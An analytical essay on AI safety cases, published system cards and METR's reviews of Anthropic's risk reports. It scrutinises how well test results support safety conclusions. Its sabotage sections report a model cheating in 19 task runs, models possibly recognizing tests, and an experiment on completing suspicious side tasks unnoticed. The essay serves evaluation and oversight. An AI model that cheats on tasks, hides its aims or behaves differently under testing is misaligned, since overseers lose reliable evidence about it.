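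Replacing the reviewer's judgement with a calculation would not obviously help. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, but had little success, and that some of the methods gave implausible results. Someone who sees "97 percent confidence" on a safety case could easily mistake it for a measurement, when the number depends on the author's guesses.

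The interviews can't show how often review fails, because Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, and no one checked whether the participants who described their practices had reached the right conclusions about particular systems. But if confidence in most safety cases depends on review by colleagues, it matters a great deal whether those colleagues have read the case and feel free to object to it.

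### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases have given false assurance in other industries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) warned that safety cases risk "a crisis of legitimacy" without trustworthy evidence that they work and are worth the cost. Researchers have written a great deal about how to structure, review and automate safety cases, but very little about whether companies should write them.

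Provan and Rae, discussing that paper, point out that most existing studies come from people with a position to defend. Supporters describe projects where they used safety cases successfully, and critics describe accidents in systems that had one. Rae, who used to work in the York group, adds that the group did much to create the modern safety case and has long promoted it, so if its researchers ask engineers why they write safety cases, some may answer that York told them to.

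Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the question. Suppose an industry averages one major accident every ten years, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over twenty years, the expected number of accidents would fall from two to one. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having at most one in that time is about 74 percent if safety cases halve the rate and 41 percent if they do nothing. A record of at most one accident is therefore only 1.8 times as likely if safety cases work. Technology and regulation would also change over those twenty years, making the record even harder to interpret.

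The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but not of how often this happens. People investigate safety cases closely after accidents, while a case that led engineers to fix a dangerous part may never become widely known. Habli and colleagues suggest starting with what engineers and regulators need from safety cases and how they use them in practice, which researchers can study without waiting for accidents.

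### Should AI developers write them?

Buhl and colleagues accept the danger of false assurance, but defend safety cases partly by pointing to their long use in other industries. That is a reasonable argument for trying the method. But those industries know little about whether it works, so their long use of it is a weak reason to trust the results.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objects on grounds much like Leveson's. He expects that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement by putting them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather researchers collected evidence about the risks of AI, including clear evidence of danger, because people disagree so much about those risks. He also doubts that companies could make a strong safety case for very capable models within a few years, or that they would stop if they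 couldn't.

Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early framework for AI safety cases, has found that thinking about safety cases improves researchers' judgement. It led him to consider failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur once millions of people use a model. He expects clearer thinking to be the main benefit. Yet he too thinks that, for now, companies should report the risks they observe instead of trying to convince everyone that their models are safe. Safety cases take more work than these reports, and he thinks governments are less likely to require them.

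Clymer is describing his own experience and Greenblatt is making a prediction, so neither has shown what happens to most researchers. Ricchiute's audit experiment found that early decisions biased what auditors later recognized, which supports Greenblatt's worry. The supporting memos in the audit experiment by Agoglia and colleagues did no such harm, but the people who wrote them had chosen their own conclusions. The danger may come mostly from giving researchers the conclusion first. A developer could reduce it by having the testers record their own verdict before anyone asks them to help write a safety case.

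*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Habli and Phillip Morgan, argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They identify hazards early and change the design to reduce them. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, and they call the model safe because tests did not find a serious problem. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests.

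A fuller safety case from an AI developer might explain how the company chose training data to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. It might also record whether managers considered the risks of a new kind of model before anyone built it. The paper also finds gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

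The Nimrod's safety case had a similar weakness. The people who wrote it tried to justify a design that others had settled decades earlier. McDermid and Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development, and recommended concentrating on hazards that people could still address. An AI company that begins its safety case after training a model has also lost the chance to make some of the safest choices, and has already spent a great deal of money on the model.

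Feakins and colleagues think a safety case that follows a system through its whole life would answer much of Greenblatt's criticism, because the people writing it would collect evidence about risks from the start. That would help if developers currently look for problems too late. But Greenblatt mainly worries about how arguing for safety affects the people whose job it is, and doing that job for longer could make them more attached to the conclusion. Their paper has little evidence on this point, and Habli, one of its authors, had previously warned that research on safety cases lacked evidence of their value.

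The two sides also disagree about what a safety case is for. Feakins and colleagues want it to shape decisions throughout development, while Greenblatt expects companies under competitive pressure to go ahead whatever the safety case concludes. If he is right, even a well-written safety case would mostly inform people outside the company, who would learn more from a frank account of the risks than from an argument that the risks are acceptable.

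## Do published system cards support their conclusions?

Published system cards often contain test results and a conclusion about safety but not the reasoning that connects them, so readers can't tell whether the conclusion follows. Researchers who checked cards in 2025 and 2026 complained about this more than about outright mistakes. Some followed a company's argument about one danger from the results to the conclusion, and others scored cards against a list of things a reader would need to know.

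### Why OpenAI rated o3 below "High"

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about biological weapons and cyberattacks with the results in the same reports. He found that the models' results often looked strong, and that the companies mostly did not explain why those results indicated safety.

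One of his examples was o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this, but that o3 was still below the threshold. The company reported four tests.

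| Test | Human comparison | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | None | Above 20% on every stage, in a version that does not refuse |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (multiple choice) | 40% (human average) | Above 40% |
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols (open-ended) | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below 54% in every version, and above 42% in only one |
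| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 63% (80th percentile of PhD experts), 80% (expert consensus) | Between 63% and 80% |

Stein-Perlman described o3 as matching or substantially outperforming the expert baseline on the last three tests. That overstates the result on the protocol test, where the only version to beat the median expert could browse the web and did not refuse. But his main objection still holds, because OpenAI did not explain how it got from these results to its conclusion, or which results would have changed that conclusion.

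In all four tests, the model answered questions on its own, but the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI could have argued that novices mainly lack skill at fixing protocols and that o3 was still fairly weak at this, or that good answers are not enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A biologist could have disputed either argument. Instead, the card reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that o3 did not reach the threshold.

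The high scores are not necessarily alarming. GPT-4o, an older model, also beat the human average on the virology test. Suppose 99 percent of models that could help a novice would beat that average, as would 90 percent of those that couldn't. Beating it would then multiply the odds that a model could help a novice by only 1.1. One reader similarly replied to Stein-Perlman that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can do well on them and still be of limited use in practice.

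If that is right, a low score on the test would be good evidence that a model can't help a novice, but after a high score the developer would need some other reason to believe this. The problem predates o3. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the card for the earlier model o1-preview, looked for tests that were clearly easier than helping a novice, since only failure on an easier task would show that the model could not do the harder one. OpenAI had published no example questions from the practical-knowledge test, so the critique could not establish exactly how hard that test was.

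### Other companies and other dangers

Google DeepMind's reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro was even shorter. The company wrote that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its evidence was the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and so did not need the same safeguards. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman noted, a model can be less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

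The companies' explanations were no clearer on cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than the earlier Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. OpenAI wrote that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. The model solved 59 percent of them, with twelve attempts at each. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger.

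But OpenAI's card also contained more useful evidence on this subject. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, ran its own set of challenges on o3, and the model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, and gave reasons, such as that o3 sometimes failed to recognize the progress it had made. In the biology section, OpenAI also distinguished between kinds of user, concluding that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not yet give novices meaningful help. However, OpenAI did not explain how the test scores supported the claim about novices.

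Stein-Perlman's other main complaint was weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research. It then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

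The companies publish too little for anyone to check elicitation systematically, so Stein-Perlman instead picked examples that looked bad, as he admits. The examples show that elicitation can change a score severalfold, but not how often it does.

### What three reports left out

A checklist makes it easier to compare companies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies, sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, model and human scores, and how the developer interpreted the results.

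In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

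| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Fixing errors in protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long answers on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. On the virology test, for example, DeepMind gave the margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. No report met the other seven. None contained an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

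Some omissions changed how the results looked. DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it did somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the virology experts had answered a harder version of the test.

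The choice of test version also affected the o3 card. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, an improvement that the easier version had not shown. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the card, but OpenAI could have warned readers that its version might be too easy to show progress.

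Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the reports probably show the industry at its best in early 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists "None" for chemical and biological tests of DeepSeek's R1. The STREAM comparison also covers only question-and-answer tests. It leaves out trials with human participants and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model, which may be better evidence.

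### Who did the testing, and on what terms

Readers also need to know about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organizations. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each of nine topics. Average scores were highest for the report's limitations (1.30) and what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the organization chose and paid the evaluators.

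Twelve of the reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. Only three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organization selected evaluators, and these mostly described the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. Seven reported what access or resources the evaluators had. None specified when the results would go out of date, for instance after further training.

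These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the work. A report that discloses that nobody reviewed it, and explains why, gets full marks for that point. But without this information, readers can't judge how much an outside evaluator's approval adds to the developer's own. Suppose a card states that outside experts found no serious problem. That is good evidence if they had two months, a version of the model without safeguards and a fee that did not depend on the result. But with only three days and the public version, they might have found nothing even in a dangerous model.

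Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. One said that writers leave out details about evaluators because they lack time or think the technical details already show that the work is good. Others said that policymakers tend not to read evaluation reports in detail, so they may not notice what is missing.

More recent outside reports show that evaluators can disclose some of this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI turned off its filters for biological risks so that the evaluators could examine the model more deeply. In another report on an OpenAI model, SecureBio warns that the human experts in its comparisons often answered only some of the questions.

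### The requirements behind the GPT-5 card

A safety claim is hard to assess if the developer never specifies what the model was supposed to achieve. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to infer these requirements from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. They found 74 claims about the model and traced them to 22 requirements that OpenAI had left implicit.

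The support was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerned fairness. That claim was a score on a standard bias test, with no definition of fairness. For a requirement about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, the researchers found only a plan for future work. The card mentioned a campaign with "12 independent PhD experts" but did not name them or explain the omission.

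Nine of the 22 requirements, as Khuu and colleagues word them, compare GPT-5 with previous models. For example, GPT-5 should make fewer false statements than they did, or deceive users less often. Meeting such a requirement shows progress, but GPT-5 could still be unsafe if the earlier models were.

Outsiders who reconstruct unstated requirements can also get them wrong. Khuu and colleagues inferred that GPT-5 was supposed to have "little to no" chemical or biological capability, and were struck that half the evidence for this concerned safeguards. But OpenAI was not arguing that GPT-5 lacked the capability. It wrote, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach. Readers should expect a company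 that takes precautions in case a model is dangerous to present evidence about safeguards. A safety case would have avoided the confusion by stating the claim first.

### Why a complete card can still be weak

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of test results for 5,816 AI models. Each test has a completeness score, which measures how many of 28 documentation fields contain information. They warn that a high score doesn't show that a model is safe or that its developer tested it well, but that developers may present it as proof of good evaluation, which they call "safetywashing". To discourage this, they don't give grades or set a pass mark, though they accept that they can't fully prevent it.

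In their own data, the median test scored only 10.7 percent for completeness. Among the tests run on GPT-5, those with a description written by an automated tool scored 93 percent, and the rest scored 11 percent. The score can easily mislead, because a program can raise it greatly without anyone improving the test.

MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of its 28 documentation fields filled in, but 98 percent of the results on it lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat them. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9 percent for a Llama 3.2 model, while another organization reported 61.8 percent for what the database treats as the same model. Readers could not tell from the test's documentation which score to believe.

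Checklists can also give credit for merely mentioning a topic. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 99.6 percent of 500 popular models on Hugging Face had a card and 75.2 percent had some safety information. Often this information was only a general disclaimer, with no account of how the model was tested.

Complete documentation makes evidence easier to check, but the check may show that the evidence is weak. For example, a developer could meet every STREAM criterion for a multiple-choice test that nearly all recent models pass, and the result would give readers almost no reason to change their estimate of the danger. Another developer could write a single paragraph about a trial in which 200 novices with access to the model all failed to produce a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. That trial could be strong evidence,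 but readers would have to take more of it on trust.

In Reuel and colleagues' database, 96.5 percent of published results lacked at least one basic setting. Where a developer and an outside organization had both reported results for the same model and test, developers supplied an average of 0 percent of the basic settings and outside organizations supplied 17 percent. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second score to compare.

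### Wrong cards and uncheckable cards

Some cards contain mistakes. The day after releasing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Two days after releasing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several charts labeled with the wrong model's name. The company listed these changes at the front of the cards.

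Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Meta's tests therefore could not support its conclusion, although the model did lack dangerous capabilities, according to Stein-Perlman.

The biology section of the o3 card has a different problem. A reader can accept its figures and still find it unconvincing, because OpenAI did not give the reasoning a critic would need to challenge. The same is true of DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

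If readers find a factual error in a system card, they can correct it and see whether the conclusion still follows. If they can't tell how the company reached its conclusion, they should stay close to what they believed before reading, perhaps with some added suspicion about why the company left the reasoning out. Readers become overconfident when they treat the missing argument as though it existed and somebody had checked it. They also go beyond the evidence if they take an unexplained conclusion as proof that the model is dangerous.

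The remedies also differ in difficulty. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, while better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort. He also doubts that better reports would change much about what companies do, since he doesn't expect test results to affect their decisions about safeguards and release very often.

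### What companies can't publish

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A realistic question about growing a pathogen could help someone who wants to grow one. Later models may also memorize the answer if the question gets into their training data, which would ruin the test. Details of elicitation could help attackers get the same results, and competitors might find them valuable.

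Reed and colleagues suggest ways around this. A developer could publish one example question with the pathogen's name blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. It could also show its full elicitation methods to an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the methods followed good practice. The STREAM standard gives credit for such confirmation when a developer withholds details for security reasons. Readers would then have to trust the third party, so they would need the information about independence and access that Staufer and colleagues found missing.

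Secrecy explains only some of the gaps. Companies can safely disclose the number of questions in a public test, and human scores that other researchers have already published. It is less clear whether companies should say in advance which results would change their conclusions. They may reasonably want to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule, and they are still learning what the tests mean. Reed and colleagues think a company could still publish a rough list of results that would worry it, and revise it later. OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic publishes thresholds for many individual tests, but Stein-Perlman complains that it mostly doesn't explain what they mean, and that at least two are absurdly high.

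The companies also disclose some of their doubts. OpenAI warned in the o3 card that its tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do. The same card included METR's view that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance about safety.

### The cards of 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI had answered one of Stein-Perlman's criticisms by changing its conclusion. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High". When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put the same statement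 at the start of the system card.

This is much clearer than the biology section of the o3 card. OpenAI accepts that the model has the capability, so it no longer has to explain why strong results show a lack of it. But the case for release now depends on safeguards, and OpenAI needs to show how often attackers get past them and how it would find out. A vague claim that the safeguards are effective would be no more useful to readers than the vague claim about o3.

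xAI made a weaker argument of this kind in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) admits that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and that the company did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities. xAI still assessed its models as generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use, and cited strong existing controls on the spread of weapons. The reader at least learns what the company is relying on. But controls on the spread of weapons are not something xAI runs or tests, and a reader would want to know whether they would stop someone who had an expert's help with biology.

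In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic still compares the model with stronger ones, noting that Sonnet 5 is no more capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. If Anthropic has shown that a stronger model is safe enough to release, a weaker model with the same safeguards should usually be safe enough too. That reasoning did not apply in 2025, because Anthropic was using the comparison to justify weaker safeguards for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4.

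The comparison is also a limited guide to alignment, because a less capable model could have worse aims than a more capable one. Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Sonnet 5 as "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models. To assess this risk, readers need evidence about Sonnet 5 itself.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms, with extra safeguards in Fable against dangerous uses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Readers therefore have to check which form each result belongs to, especially since Anthropic mixed up the two names on charts in the June card. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was also highly relevant. Someone who reads only the new card may therefore see a conclusion but miss the argument for it.

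## What did outside reviewers find in Anthropic's risk reports?

METR, the evaluator that got a much higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. It has mostly agreed with the company about how much risk its models pose, but has often found the evidence or reasoning too weak to support that conclusion. Anthropic gives METR unpublished versions of the reports and answers many of its questions, so METR's reviews are the best record of how a public safety document compares with the material behind it.

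METR usually rates the evidence and reasoning for a claim separately from whether it believes the claim. It can therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as it did with part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026).

### A survey of 16 employees

That part of the February report covered the danger that a model could do scientific research without people. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in April 2026, sets out Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, so it judged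 the risk in those fields to be low too.

The argument depended entirely on the claim about entry-level researchers, and the main evidence for that claim was the survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had little other evidence, and it conceded in a system card passage quoted in *The Memo* (2026) that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule the capability out.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it immediately, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

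Eleven of them chose it. Three others answered that a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The February report summed up the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

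| Answer | At first | After the follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Never directly answered | 0 | 1 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's private correspondence with METR. One of the five had never directly told Anthropic that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the report still counted a missing answer as a "no". METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-ups.

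METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the exchanges, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which can bias a survey even without pressure. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have been thinking of a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, and Anthropic did not check their answers for that misunderstanding.

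The follow-ups may have changed the result a great deal. As an invented example, if the eleven each meant 1 percent, the three who answered "likely" meant 60 percent, and the two who answered "already possible" meant 90 percent, the average of the first answers would be 23 percent. If all 16 people meant 1 percent afterwards, the follow-ups would have reduced the average to 1 percent. The chance that a model has a capability is much higher than the chance that it causes a catastrophe, but on figures like these, most of the reassurance would come from five exchanges that readers of the report cannot see.

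The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title included "ASL 4", the stricter safety level being considered, and Anthropic told employees in the opening line that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed the wording and the small number of participants as minor issues.

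METR was more concerned about whether staff can answer such questions well. Its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people could judge the most a model might do after spending little time with it. The estimates of productivity gains in the Opus 4.6 system card, which ranged from 30 to 700 percent, give these doubts some support. Gains may really have differed between jobs, but probably not by that much.

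### Gaps in the argument

Anthropic's survey asked only whether AI could replace researchers completely. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically before then. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction, progress could become much faster and bring the same dangers. Even a truthful "no" from a perfect survey would not have ruled this out.

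METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought this was probably correct. If a model could automate weapons research first, a survey about AI research would give no warning, and the February report contained no explicit argument against that possibility. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work.

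METR could identify which step of the argument it doubted. It rated itself "uncertain" about whether a lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low, but it agreed with the claims before and after that step.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but on different evidence. It wrote in its review summary that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of anyone automating a field with it. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found useful but not sufficient by themselves.

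The months of public use are good evidence that the model could not replace a team of researchers. Many people had access to it, and anyone who had managed this would have had a strong incentive to tell people or sell the result. METR could use this evidence because it started its review in March and delivered it in late April, well after the release. Anthropic did not have it when deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. An approver who became sure in February because of the survey reached the right answer with unwarranted confidence, like Rushby's Alice, who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

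The same method cannot justify releasing the next model, because an unreleased model has no months-long record of safe public use. METR therefore recommended better evidence for future reports. An employee survey could offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage. It could also include more employees, use neutral wording, and state how long each person had used the model. METR also suggested tracking metrics that might change before full automation, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

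### What METR disputed about sabotage

METR had already reviewed two reports on sabotage, with a similar mix of agreement and criticism. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk. It thought the evidence was generally clear and, taken as a whole, good enough to support that conclusion, a better verdict than it later gave on automated research.

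METR's main objection was that Anthropic had applied one of its claims too broadly. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and used this as evidence that the model was unlikely to be distorting its alignment tests. But recognizing a test may be a simple task, and METR thought a model could learn to do it without any visible reasoning. A limit on complex tasks therefore did not rule out such distortion. METR considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage by Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, and was only slightly less confident in the overall conclusion.

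Some of the evidence had little weight. Anthropic noted that users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and offered this as one sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with whether it can carry out such plans. If a very capable model is about as easy to trick as a less capable one, this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

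Anthropic also described trials in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought the company might be overstating what these trials showed. The planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was not surprising and was little evidence that the same auditors would notice a rare or subtle one. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the difficulty of several kinds of sabotage, although a model might be able to carry out some of them if no precautions were in place.

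METR had stronger objections to the report on Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Many of the tests put the model in artificial situations, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often the model realized this or how it behaved when it did. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed other faults too. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. METR warned that this comparison is rough because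 it had used different software and checks for the two models.

The other major disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities, where Anthropic again relied on the survey. The sabotage report gave the result as "0 of 16 participants". METR said this somewhat overstated the result, because five people had changed their answers only after the follow-ups. METR recommended replacing the survey with tests hard enough to show what the model could not do, and thought developers could still build them.

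Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. In one of its lesser objections, METR used private information about how the training had changed, and judged the changes too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong reassurance. A reader of the public report could have noticed that Anthropic's argument depended on similarity, but could not have checked how similar the models were.

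Private information sometimes made METR less worried, but not always on every point. Anthropic told METR that one experiment, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught. This was sensible, because even an error whose discovery is reassuring is evidence about the process behind the experiments as well as about the one result.

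In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It listed as one limitation the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes, an issue METR had pressed in both earlier reviews. METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its argument is coherent, but they are less likely to discover that a survey answer is missing, which METR learned only by corresponding with the company.

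### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The largest known difference between the public and private versions of a risk report concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's 186-page public *Risk Report* (2026) for August still called the risk from automated research "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis published the next day, found the company noticeably less sure than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

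METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic reported a speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

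The exact number matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model's developers have reached the threshold if they observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

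A small gap between an estimate and a threshold means little if the estimate is rough. Suppose 1.97 was the best estimate of the speed-up, with the true figure equally likely to be higher or lower and a 90 percent chance that it was between 1.5 and 2.6. If the logarithm of the speed-up followed a normal distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeded the threshold of 2 would be about 46 percent. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce this chance, perhaps to 30 or 40 percent. The interval is invented, but any reasonable one would leave a substantial chance that the speed-up was above 2. A reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have thought the chance was close to zero.

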